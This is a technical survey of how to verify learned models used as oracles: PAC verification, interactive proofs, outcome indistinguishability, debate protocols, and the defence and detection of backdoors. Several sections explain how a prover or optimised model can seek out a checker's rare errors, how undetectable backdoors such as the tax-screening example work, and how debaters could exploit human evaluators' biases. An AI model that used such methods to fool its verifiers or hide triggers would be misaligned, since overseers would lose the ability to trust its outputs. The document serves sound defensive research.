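A proof about M's weights becomes useful when many computations rely on the same model. The verifier can test M against T once, on random questions. After that, it only checks proofs that the committed model gave the answers, without using T again. The test gives the verifier a guarantee of the same form as a PAC guarantee: with high confidence, M is wrong on at most a fraction α of questions from a certain distribution.

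Suppose α is 0.001 and a computation makes 10,000 queries to M, each drawn from that distribution. M then gives about 10 wrong answers on average. If the computation needs every answer to be right and the errors are independent, it succeeds only about once in 22,000 runs.

A 1%-robust computation fails only if more than 100 answers are wrong, which practically never happens with independent errors. But the errors in one run may share a cause, for example if all the complaints concern a product whose jargon M misreads. Even then, at least 90% of runs give the right output, because if more than a tenth had over 100 wrong answers, the average number of wrong answers per run would be above 10.

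The distribution has to match the questions that come up when M itself is answering. If the queries are adaptive, an early mistake by M can lead to follow-up questions that rarely occur in records of T's judgements, and M may do worse on them. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs that someone chose to exploit M's mistakes.

Exact computations need a far more accurate model. With an error rate of one in 100,000, M gets all 10,000 answers right in at least 90% of runs. But to confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the verifier has to query T on about 300,000 random questions and find no mistake in M's answers. That is 30 times as many queries as one computation needs, so the test saves work only if more than 30 such computations rely on it.

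A second prover doesn't help if the verifier can only get random labelled examples. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies two provers who each argue for a different model, and proves that the verifier still needs on the order of 1/η examples to choose correctly to within an error of η. In the hard case, the models differ on one rare input, and the dishonest prover behaves as an honest one would if its model were right. As in the flipped-answer attack, the verifier can't tell which model is right until that input appears in its sample. If the verifier could choose its questions, the honest prover could name the input and the verifier could ask for its label.

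### Is there a better model?

In PAC verification, the verifier checks whether M is nearly as accurate as the best function in a given class. In the easy case, where some function in the class matches T perfectly, Goldwasser and colleagues have the verifier accept a proposed function if it is wrong on at most 0.9ε of a random sample. This test takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, however large the class is, while learning takes at least on the order of d/ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

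The "agnostic" case makes no assumption about T. If a proposed function is wrong on 15% of the examples, the verifier can't tell from that error rate whether it is the best in the class or a poor choice. This matters when a company delivers a mediocre model and blames the task, but it matters less for the step from M to T, which depends only on M's error rate. A model that is wrong 15% of the time is no use in a 1%-robust computation, even if no function in the class does better.

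The prover can show that no better function exists by supplying what Goldwasser and colleagues call a certificate of loss. For example, each deadline rule accepts any deadline of at most t days. Suppose the prover points out that 10% of all examples are deadlines under 30 days that the lawyer rejected, and another 10% are deadlines over 60 days that the lawyer accepted. A rule with t of at least 30 is wrong about the whole first group, and a rule with a smaller t is wrong about the whole second group, so every rule has an error rate of at least 10%. The verifier only has to estimate the sizes of the two groups. A proposed rule with an error rate of 12% is then within two percentage points of the best.

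Verification takes fewer examples than learning when there are many thresholds, such as a separate limit for each of d types of contract. Learning the thresholds takes on the order of d examples. Goldwasser and colleagues show that about √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to verify that their error is at most twice the best possible error, plus ε. The prover sends d certificates, and the verifier checks that the errors are spread across the types as the prover claims.

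The verifier can do this with so few examples because it counts how often types repeat. Suppose the prover claims that the errors are spread evenly over 10,000 types. Among 1,000 random errors, the verifier then expects about 50 pairs of the same type. If the errors fall on only half the types, it should see about 100. It can detect this difference even though it has seen no errors for most types. Without a prover, estimating the best possible error rate for this class takes about as many examples as learning, up to logarithmic factors.

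For some classes, the prover barely reduces the number of examples the verifier needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one from about d² questions and a random selection of functions that each output yes on half the questions and no on the other half. Suppose T always outputs yes. Every function in the class is then wrong on half the questions, and the best function is the one whose wrong half comes up least often. To identify it, the verifier has to learn which questions are rare, which takes on the order of d examples, about as many as learning the class. The verifier can still estimate the proposed function's own error rate from a few examples, but needs many more to compare it with the others.

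Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that the saving is never more than quadratic if T's answers can be arbitrary. For every class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² labelled examples, because with fewer it can't tell whether the labels are fair coin tosses or have a slight bias that some function in the class could exploit. They also give a verifier that achieves the √d dependence for rules that accept any number within d intervals. Finally, they propose a weaker goal, where the verifier only has to establish that a model is about as good as a named algorithm would produce on average. This suits methods that work well in practice but have no proof that they find the best model.

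### When only the prover can choose the questions

A verifier may have nothing but a file of past judgements, while the prover can put any question to the lawyer. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can be enough for a large family of functions, which they describe with Fourier analysis. Any yes-or-no function of n features is a weighted sum of parities. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, then

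x₁ AND x₂ = ¼(1 − (−1)^x₁ − (−1)^x₂ + (−1)^(x₁+x₂)).

This sum has four terms, however many other features there are. Functions with few terms are called Fourier-sparse, and they include many decision trees. Once a learner knows which parities occur, it can estimate their weights from random examples. But cryptographers generally assume that finding the parities from random examples alone is hard. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds them quickly if it can choose which inputs to query.

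In the protocol, the verifier runs this algorithm and sends its questions to the prover. It arranges them so that its own file already gives it the answers to a random subset, and the prover can't tell which ones. If the prover lies about a tenth of the questions, 50 hidden checks expose it with more than 99% probability. The verifier then estimates the weights from its own examples.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* reduces the number of examples needed. Finding the t heaviest parities to within a small error now takes a number of examples that depends on t and the error but not on n. For rules that depend on at most k features, on the order of 2ᵏ examples are enough, however many features there are in total. Exact verification of such rules also took about 2ᵏ queries, but it required the oracle to follow one of the rules exactly, whereas this protocol allows T to be any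 function. The paper also covers constant-depth circuits with AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates, with a weaker guarantee on the error. In 2024, nobody knew how to learn these circuits efficiently from random examples without a prover. All three protocols assume that every combination of features is equally likely, which is not true of real contracts.

The paper also proves that if the honest prover may have unlimited computing power, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class and any distribution. This doesn't contradict Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound, which relies on labels that can differ each time the same question comes up. The new theorem assumes that T gives one fixed answer to each question, which makes verification much easier.

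### Certificates that anyone can check

All these protocols require the prover to be available when the verifier checks. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) removes this requirement for algorithms that learn by querying averages, such as the share of examples on which a draft rule is wrong. To answer k such queries reliably, a learner needs a number of examples that grows with √k, because each query may depend on earlier answers, which can reveal accidents in the data.

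The prover publishes the learned model together with all k answers. The questions are now fixed, so a user can check all the answers on one new sample, whose size grows only with log k. About 740 examples are enough to estimate one percentage to within five points with 95% confidence, and about 2,600 are enough for 10,000 percentages at once. Each user draws the sample from their own cases. If the check succeeds, the model is valid for those cases, even if the prover trained it on different ones. For example, a law firm in Texas could use its own contracts to check a model that a company trained on contracts from New York.

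The limitation is computing time. Ngo and Kim show that to confirm a model is nearly the best in a class of VC dimension d, a verifier that uses only such averages must request a number of them that grows exponentially with √d.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, let the prover describe the entire distribution of questions and labels. The verifier checks only that no function in the class has a noticeably different error rate under the description than under the real distribution. It can then find the best function from the description without any more examples. For rules with k intervals, the check takes on the order of √k/ε² examples, which is optimal.

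They also give the first such protocol for rules that accept a point if it lies in any of k separate rectangles. The number of examples it needs grows as k^(6/7) times a power of log k. In two dimensions, even ignoring constants, the logarithmic factor outweighs the saving until k exceeds about 10²⁴, so the protocol has no practical use yet.

Proving that two distributions differ is much easier than proving that they match. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a prover's help, a verifier can confirm that a distribution over k outcomes is far from uniform using a constant number of samples. To confirm that it is uniform, the verifier needs on the order of √k samples, even with several provers who all know the distribution.

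A coin-toss game illustrates the reason. The verifier picks a random question, tosses a coin, and shows the prover either T's answer or M's answer without saying which it is. If M is wrong on 30% of questions, a prover that knows both functions can identify the source 65% of the time, and a few hundred rounds are enough to establish that M and T differ. But a prover that wants M to look accurate can guess at random, so its failure to identify the source doesn't prove that M matches T.

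### Models that pass every test in a class

M matches T in a weaker sense if no test from a fixed class can tell them apart. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, boosting, and efficiently simulating every high-entropy distribution*, prove that every function T with values between 0 and 1, however complicated, has an efficient simulator h that matches it in this sense. Every circuit of a given polynomial size has nearly the same correlation with h as with T.

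A short argument shows why such an h exists:

1. Start with h(x) = 1/2 for every question x.
2. Look for a test f, with values between 0 and 1, for which the average of f(x)(T(x) − h(x)) is more than ε above or below zero.
3. If there is one, add εf to h or subtract it, depending on the sign, and cut off any values below 0 or above 1. Then repeat step 2.

Each correction lowers the average of (T(x) − h(x))² by at least ε². This average starts at no more than 1/4, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 for ε = 0.05. The simulator therefore combines a modest number of tests from the class, although finding a suitable test for each correction may be hard.

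A simulator of this kind is larger than the tests it passes, so a larger test might distinguish it from the function it imitates. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) prove that every yes-or-no function, including one that answers at random with fixed probabilities, also has an efficient simulator that passes tests polynomially larger than itself. The size of these tests depends on the function.

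*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) applies the same idea to predictions about individuals. A predictor gives each individual i a probability, for example a 70% chance that the lawyer will accept passage i. A test A sees a random individual together with either the real outcome o or an outcome õ drawn with the predicted probability. The predictor is outcome-indistinguishable if, for every test in the class,

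|Pr[A(i, o) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) calls this basic version "no-access" because the tests have no access to the predictor itself. In stronger versions, the tests can also use its predictions or its code.

This standard limits errors in averages but not in single answers. Suppose the individuals are the contract's 2,000 passages, and M is wrong only about the one bad passage. No test can detect a difference of more than 1/2,000, so M passes with ε = 0.0005 even though the verdict on the contract is wrong.

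The predictor can even be wrong about a large share of the answers. If the lawyer accepts half the passages, in a pattern that no test in the class can detect, a predictor that gives every passage a 50% chance passes all the tests. Its estimate of the number of acceptable passages will be close to correct. But if it has to answer yes or no, it disagrees with the lawyer about half the time, so the bridge from M to T fails for any useful ε. (The converse does hold: a model that disagrees with T on at most a fraction ε of questions passes every test to within ε.)

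Parity is again the extreme case. If the lawyer's 1,000 answers look like coin tosses, their parity is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the parity of 1,000 simulated answers. Although the two parities have the same distribution, a prover that computed the parity from simulated answers would be right only half the time.

Even so, UK AISI expects that theorems about Bayesian forms of AI oversight will need weaker goals of this kind. Computing the true probabilities can take exponential time, so UK AISI suggests requiring only that an AI system's outputs be outcome-indistinguishable from them.

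### Small circuits that call heuristic functions

UK AISI also lists an open problem about oracles that nobody has specified. Future interpretability research may uncover the overall structure of a model's computation without explaining all its parts. UK AISI proposes representing such a model as a small circuit that calls heuristic functions. For instance, one function might recognise an ambiguous clause, and another might estimate how a court would read it. People would understand how the circuit combines the functions' answers but not how the functions produce them. UK AISI asks which situations in AI safety fit this description.

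Because the circuit is small, it doesn't have to be robust to wrong answers. If it makes 20 calls and each function is wrong on 0.1% of the questions it receives, all 20 answers are right at least 98% of the time. The verifier may also be able to work out which calls can change the output and test those functions more thoroughly.

It is less clear what these functions should be compared with. The lawyer can say whether a clause is acceptable, but a function inside a model may track something that people have no word for, so there may be no T to query. Tests from a fixed class are a partial substitute. For the related problem of defining honesty, UK AISI suggests requiring that no small circuit with access to the heuristic functions can distinguish a model's correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. If such a circuit existed, the model would have had the means to detect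 its own mistakes.

UK AISI also asks whether the small-circuit assumption would make backdoors easier to find. A backdoor makes a model behave differently on a trigger input, and according to some theorems, finding one can be computationally infeasible. Most encryption techniques require large circuits, so those theorems may not apply to a model whose top level is small.

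## Errors that a prover can seek out

Suppose M wrongly approves one bad passage in 1,000. It would look almost perfect in a random test, but a prover trying to get a bad clause into the contract can keep rewording it until M approves. If each version is like a fresh random draw from the bad passages, this takes about 1,000 attempts, and the proof that M approved the final wording is valid.

The prover doesn't have to intend to deceive. If a developer trains a drafting model to win M's approval, training rewards every draft that M approves, including the bad ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same effect in AI-generated research, where optimisation favours the mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss. UK AISI applies the point to learning theory in general, where a guarantee of success with probability 1 − ε usually treats the failures as random. In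 the worst case, a capable model controls when they happen.

If a prover can make each question at most c times as likely as it was in the test, it can raise M's error rate by at most a factor of c. For example, picking the best of ten random drafts makes any draft at most ten times as likely, so an error rate of 0.1% rises to at most 1%. A prover that can write whatever it likes has no such limit.

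### Who chooses the questions

In the protocols of Chen and colleagues, the circuit and its input determine every question. A prover that controls neither can redirect later questions only by lying about earlier answers, and the spot checks limit how often it can lie. The contract also has a fixed circuit, which goes through the passages in turn, but the prover wrote those passages and can therefore influence the questions without lying.

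Debate gives the provers more control. Suppose M replaces the lawyer as judge and has a 0.1% chance of error on each question, independently of the others. In a record of 2,000 answers, a random check has a 0.1% chance of finding an error. But there is an 86% chance that the record contains at least one error, and a dishonest debater can search for it. The table shows what an average error rate of α still guarantees in each case.

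| What determines the questions | Example | What α still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed circuit and an outside input | Complaint count | An average error rate of about α, if the complaints resemble the test questions |
| A fixed circuit and an input from the prover | Contract | Nothing about this particular text |
| The verifier's random choice | Low-degree oracle, with a random point added to the curve | A wrong answer to the verifier's query with probability about α, whatever the prover does |
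| A debater's choice from a fixed computation | Doubly-efficient debate | Little, since one error anywhere in the record can decide the debate |
| The prover's own argument | Prover-estimator debate | Nothing, unless someone measures α on the questions that trained debaters ask |

### Exceptions that no efficient test finds

It can be infeasible for the verifier to find M's errors before the prover does. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test detects. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the result. In one, a tester that can only query the backdoored model cannot find any input on which it differs from the original. In the other, which holds in some cases, even a tester with the weights cannot tell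 the two models apart.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns. The model is right about 90% of random returns. But for every fraudulent return, a small change, perhaps in how the taxpayer writes the address, makes the model accept it. Only the seller can find these changes, and it charges tax evaders for them.

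The 2022 theorem shows that such models exist. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

### Recognising the exception when it comes up

A verifier may not have to find the backdoor in advance if it can recognise the trigger when the prover uses it. Christiano and colleagues study this possibility as a game:

1. An attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
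2. Chance picks the trigger, an input x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks another function f* from the class. It has to differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time. It sees a full description of the function and has to say which pair it received.

They call the class ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with at least that probability.

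For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is 1 minus an amount proportional to dε, where d is the class's VC dimension, but never less than the 1/2 that guessing achieves. To reach the best confidence, the defender uses the function it received to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, predicts the answer at the suspicious input using only these labels, and compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. A sample this small contains no altered input about four times in five, and then the backdoor can't affect the prediction. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

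With d = 100 and ε = one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs and the defender wins more than 99.8% of the time. With ε = one in 1,000, each sample has 200 inputs, too few to learn the function, and the bound guarantees no protection. No method can do much better, because on some set of d inputs the class contains every pattern of answers, so the attacker can flip the answer at the trigger and leave the others unchanged.

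### Why the trigger has to be random

Christiano and colleagues show what goes wrong without a random trigger. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 at exactly one input. In the contract, this means the lawyer objects to exactly one possible passage. The class has VC dimension 1, and defence is easy if the trigger is random. The altered function almost always has to output 1 at the trigger, and the defender notices because a random input hardly ever produces a 1.

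If the attacker chooses f after seeing the trigger, it can pick an f that outputs 1 there and an f* that outputs 1 somewhere else. At the trigger, f* outputs 0, as it does at nearly every input, so the defender can only guess. A prover that writes the contract is in a similar position. It can include the passage the lawyer would reject and supply a model that rejects a different one, so it looks normal when the model accepts the bad passage.

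If an attacker has partial control of the trigger and can choose among n random inputs, the defender's chance of missing the backdoor rises by at most a factor of n. In the example with d = 100 and ε = one in a million, that chance is about 0.2% for a single random trigger and at most about 20% for the best of 100. From about 500 inputs on, the bound is useless because it reaches 100%.

### Defence can be easier than learning

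A defender with limited computing time can use the same method if an efficient PAC learner exists for the class, so efficient learnability implies efficient defendability. The converse is false, at least when all parties share a random oracle. Christiano and colleagues use the oracle to define 2ⁿ random-looking functions on n-bit inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn them from examples, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close to f. The large distance between functions protects this class, and the same property let a verifier check a description of an oracle with a few random queries.

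The example is somewhat artificial. UK AISI lists finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable as a central open problem.

For decision trees whose inputs are all equally likely, the defender only has to look at the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches. A leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in f and one at depth k* in f*, the two trees also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves, and these inputs make up at least 2^−(k+k*) of the total. So if ε is very small, at least one of the two leaves must be deep.

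Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and disagree on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. A random input reaches depth 20 or more in f less than 0.1% of the time. If the trigger doesn't reach that depth in f, its leaf in f* has a depth of at least 21. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches depth 20, with an error rate below 0.1% in either case. This takes one evaluation of the tree and no examples, so it is much faster than learning. But it also requires the trigger to be random, since an attacker could otherwise choose an input that already reaches a deep leaf in f.

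Christiano and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient defence is impossible for general circuits of polynomial size, which can represent large neural networks. No polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when the trigger is random and f* differs from f only at the trigger. The proof assumes that one can scramble circuits so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent circuits a scrambled version came from.

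Looking for unusual activity inside the model isn't always enough either. Thomas Read found two formulas that disagree on a single input, even though on random inputs every gate in the altered formula receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect ordinary training to produce their scrambled circuits, but they think less formal kinds of obfuscation are plausible. They also point out that a developer who can see the whole training process has information that the defender in the game lacks. In their impossibility proof, anyone with the secret key behind the original function could expose the trigger.

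### Removing exceptions without finding them

Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input, which fits a prover that writes the contract, but they need an assumption about the target T. Their only assumption about M is that it is accurate on average, which the verifier can confirm with on the order of 1/ε² random examples, where ε is the permitted error rate. The attacker may otherwise corrupt M in any way.

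One method covers targets close to a function whose Fourier weights are each either zero or at least τ in magnitude. If M's average squared error is at most a small multiple of τ², M must put substantial weight on every parity that has nonzero weight in that function. The verifier finds these parities by running the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on M, then estimates their weights from its own random examples of T. The result is essentially the same for every sufficiently accurate M, with or without a backdoor. The verifier doesn't need the hidden test questions it used with a live prover, because M is a fixed function whose answers don't depend on earlier queries.

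The method covers rules that depend on about log n of the n features. For 1,000 features, M's error rate can be at most about one in a million, ignoring constants. The verifier runs in time polynomial in n, while the known method for learning such rules from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps.

A second method adapts self-correction to scores that are close to a linear function of n real-valued features. To find the score at an input x*, the verifier queries M at two points on a line through x*, each uniformly random by itself, and extrapolates linearly from their scores to x*. An attacker who prepared wrong answers at x*, or even at every input near it, therefore can't affect most of these queries. The verifier repeats the procedure and takes the median.

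This requires no examples of T, and the number of queries to M doesn't grow with n. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 100 features, M's scores have to be accurate to within 1/2,000 of a point on most inputs to give a result within one point. For polynomials of degree 3 in 100 features, leaving out constants, M has to be about 700 million times as precise as the final answer. Self-correction over a finite field avoids this problem because the values are exact.

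Both methods assume a simple distribution. The first assumes that every combination of features is equally likely, and the second assumes uniformly random points. Like self-correction, they also return the rule's answer where the target departs from the rule. Goldwasser and colleagues promise an answer that an attacker can't manipulate, but it may not be correct for a particular input.

### Learning to check an argument step by step

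A learned model can also check reasoning instead of judging passages. A prover writes out an argument, and the model accepts or rejects each step given the ones before it. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how many examples it takes to learn such a verifier, assuming that the correct verifier belongs to a known class H.

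If the arguments always come from the same source, the task is ordinary PAC learning. The learner sees random arguments, each marked as correct or with its first faulty step. For a set H of possible verifiers, error rate ε and failure probability δ, (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough. With about a million possible verifiers (2²⁰), an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the learner needs at most about 1,700 arguments.

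This guarantee no longer holds when the prover can react to the verifier. If the verifier rejects step 5, the prover can rewrite it and try again until something passes, and these later attempts no longer come from the original source. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, in which the problems still come from a fixed distribution but the arguments can come from any source.

If each problem has only a few correct arguments and the learner sees all of them for each training problem, the stronger goal requires at most as many training problems as the weaker goal requires arguments. The learner can generate its own negative examples by treating any step that departs from all the correct arguments as faulty. This works only if the set of possible steps is finite, and the verifier will reject valid arguments that its teacher didn't include.

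Another method applies when a problem has many correct arguments and the learner sees one at random. The learned verifier accepts an argument only if every member of H that fits the examples would accept it. The correct verifier is always one of these members, so the learned one never accepts a faulty argument, whatever the problem, and a dishonest prover has no wrong acceptances to find. The learned verifier can err only by rejecting correct arguments, and the training examples limit those errors on average.

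This can require a very large number of examples. For the same million verifiers, the general bound is about 727 million examples to accept at least 90% of the correct arguments on 99% of problems, with 95% confidence. Balcan and colleagues prove that some classes need a number of examples proportional to |H|. In their construction, each verifier rejects a different group of arguments and accepts everything else, so correct examples can rule out only one group at a time.

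Some classes require far fewer examples. Suppose there are 20 possible axioms, and each verifier accepts exactly the arguments that use only axioms from a particular subset. There are again 2²⁰ verifiers, but the learner only has to accept arguments whose axioms it has already seen in correct arguments. The number of examples it needs is proportional to 20 rather than to a million. The same reduction is possible whenever, for any two verifiers in H, H also contains the verifier that accepts exactly the arguments both accept.

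### Allowing a few mistakes

The sequel, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), drops the fixed distribution. The problems and arguments can arrive in any order, even one designed to fool the learner, and an expert points out each mistake. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining verifiers rules out at least half of them with every mistake, so if it starts with a million verifiers, it makes at most 20 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a faulty argument may have to make more than a million mistakes, all of them wrong rejections.

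The best compromise between wrong approvals and wrong rejections depends on the class. Suppose the lawyer objects to exactly one of 2,000 passages, and the learner has to judge them one by one. If it must never approve the bad passage, it may wrongly reject all 1,999 good ones first. If it is allowed one wrong approval, it can approve everything until the lawyer corrects it, and then it knows the rule. This works well when each mistake does little harm, but in a contract a single wrong approval may cause the whole loss.

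Balcan and colleagues also show that learners should train on arguments that arise from their own decisions, because records of an expert checking the same prover can be misleading. If the learner rejects a step that the expert would have accepted, the prover tries something else, which may contain a kind of fault that rarely appears in the expert's records. In their construction, training on the expert's records increases the rate of wrong acceptances by a factor proportional to the VC dimension.

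### When the target itself is wrong

All these defences treat T's answers as correct, but a prover can also look for the lawyer's own mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when they oversee more capable AI systems. According to UK AISI, such biases are strongly correlated across judges and over time, so majority votes don't remove them. Even a model that matched the lawyer perfectly would reproduce these errors.

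In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob first chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever Alice's argument leads to a marked question, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that withstands every possible set of errors of that size.

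The result depends heavily on the distribution of questions. This could be the questions people normally receive, but debaters might ask very strange questions that all fall within the small fraction people get wrong. It could instead be the questions that trained debaters actually ask. UK AISI notes that developers can always observe these, but it is still an assumption that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

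Neither option helps with the contract. Its 2,000 passages are a tiny share of all the passages lawyers read, so under the first option Bob could mark every one of them. Under the second, if the debate is only about these passages and each is equally likely, ε = 1/2,000 lets Bob change one answer, which is enough to defeat an honest Alice who defends a flawless contract.

Bob's rule may also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, who says whether to mark a given question. The verifier resets Cliff after each question to keep his answers consistent, and tests him on random questions to make sure that he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff has to work out his whole strategy before the debate begins, and Irving doesn't know how to let him develop it along the way.

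In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with the human ones. Irving replies that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly. This would show how much error the system can tolerate while remaining useful, but not how much error people make.

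Another objection in the comments replaces the human with an oracle that knows whether any program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob can mark them all. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

UK AISI still lists the problem as open, including for prover-estimator debate, where the estimator would have to block questions that exploit human bias. A more modest goal is a protocol that reports uncertainty whenever some set of errors of size ε could reverse the result.

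## What is known about trained models and real tasks

Whether these protocols would work in practice depends partly on properties of trained models and real tasks that have to be measured. A protocol for low-degree oracles needs a model whose answers follow a simple rule. A protocol for robust computations needs a model that rarely disagrees with people, and a task whose result stays the same despite the remaining mistakes.

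### Do trained models follow simple rules?

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) studied this one text at a time. The method masks random words in a film review and records how positive a model rates the remaining text. A review of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions, so the model's score is a function of n yes-or-no features, each recording whether a word is present. Like any such function, it is a weighted sum of parities. SPEX searches for the parities with large weights, most of which involve fewer than five words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, it finds that "never" and "fails" jointly affect the score.

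R² is the share of the variation in the score that the fit explains. On 10,000 random masks per text, the average R² was 1.00 for reviews of 8 to 15 words, 0.93 for 32 to 63 words and 0.71 for more than 1,000 words. The fits for the longest reviews had only about 82 terms, but finding them took roughly 43,000 queries per review. On questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, R² was between 0.48 and 0.67. The models were small, with at most about three billion parameters.

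Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that when a group of words has a large weight, on average more than 80% of the groups made by removing one of its words do too. They used this pattern to match SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many queries.

These fits predict a real-valued score, while a lawyer answers yes or no. Suppose a fit predicts answers written as +1 and −1, with a mean squared error of η. Rounding its prediction to the nearer value gives a wrong answer only where the prediction is off by at least 1. The squared error there is also at least 1, so the rounded fit is wrong on at most a fraction η of inputs. If yes and no are equally common, η is 1 − R², so an R² of 0.93 means at most 7% wrong answers and an R² of 0.71 means at most 29%. If 95% of the answers are yes, an R² of 0.71 means at most 5.5% wrong answers, but always guessing yes would be wrong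 only 5% of the time.

The guarantee holds only on the distribution tested. In SPEX, that distribution is texts with about half their words missing. SPEX also fits a separate formula to each text, so its results don't show that one short formula describes a model's answers about different contracts.

A low-degree polynomial can fit an oracle almost perfectly even when the polynomial that matches it exactly has a high degree. Suppose an oracle with 20 features always returns the first feature, except on one of the 1,048,576 combinations. A fit with a single term has a mean squared error of about four in a million, but a polynomial that matches every answer must have degree 20, because correcting a single combination takes a term that multiplies all 20 features. Over the real numbers, dropping a term with a tiny weight hardly changes the result. A finite field has no tiny numbers, and dropping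 a term changes the polynomial's value at almost every point of a large field. If the high-degree terms were dropped, the low-degree protocol would verify the rule without its exception, which could be the one bad passage.

Approximate fits are more useful for methods that use Fourier weights to check models or remove backdoors, because those methods tolerate small errors. But these methods can reproduce the lawyer's judgement only if the lawyer's answers are close to a sum of a few parities, and SPEX measures only the model's answers.

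The fitted rule can also change with the wording of the prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. They split each output into interactions, the extra effects of words that appear together, and found that the strongest 3–5% nearly reproduced the output. In their case studies, however, 60–80% of these strong interactions reversed or changed greatly in size after a trivial edit to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", even when the model's answer stayed the same. A prover that describes a model by such a rule would therefore also have to specify the exact prompt.

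### Low sensitivity and rare exceptions

Other researchers study how often a small change in the input changes the answer. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at an input is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity at every input, while a majority vote has sensitivity 0 at most inputs, because one flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied.

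*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are biased towards low sensitivity. With probability 1, a transformer with random weights, L layers and width D has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) inputs of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length N. A function chosen by coin tosses has at least one such input only about 63% of the time. Random transformers therefore almost never compute parity on long inputs. The bias persisted when Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on artificial tasks, and the models learned majority but not parity.

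The theorem doesn't specify how long the inputs must be. It also rules out returning the first bit of a very long input, though trained transformers do this reliably at moderate lengths.

A function can have low average sensitivity and still contain the isolated exceptions that defeat a verifier. For example, a function of 20 bits that outputs 1 at only one input has sensitivity 20 there, 1 at each of the 20 neighbouring inputs and 0 everywhere else. Its average sensitivity is about 0.00004, far below that of a majority vote. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) explains that sensitivity is polynomially related to a function's degree. A limit on the sensitivity at every input would therefore be much more useful than a low average, but random tests can't establish one.

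A simple model may also approximate its target poorly. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) examines transformers that learn from inputs with random errors. The best predictor from such inputs tends to be less sensitive to changes in the input than the true function is. On 3,200 random rules that each depended on a few features, transformers did worse when this difference in sensitivity was larger. A model that learns from messy records of a lawyer's decisions might likewise miss the lawyer's exceptions.

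### How often trained judges disagree with people

A robust computation can use a complex model, as long as the model agrees with people often enough. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents produce professional documents, such as engineering reports and spreadsheets, and had another model, GPT-6 Luna, grade them against lists of criteria. On 50 tasks, GPT-6 Luna agreed with human experts on 96.2% of criteria, and the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. An expert had already spent three to eight hours solving each task and writing its list, so the criteria state the expected values. GPT-6 Luna only had to compare the document with the list, which is much easier than deciding whether a new passage is acceptable.

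Agreement is much lower when people compare whole documents. In *GDPval* (2025), experts took over an hour on each comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time and with a trained grader 66% of the time. MKA's smaller questions may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ, and the graders are about a year apart.

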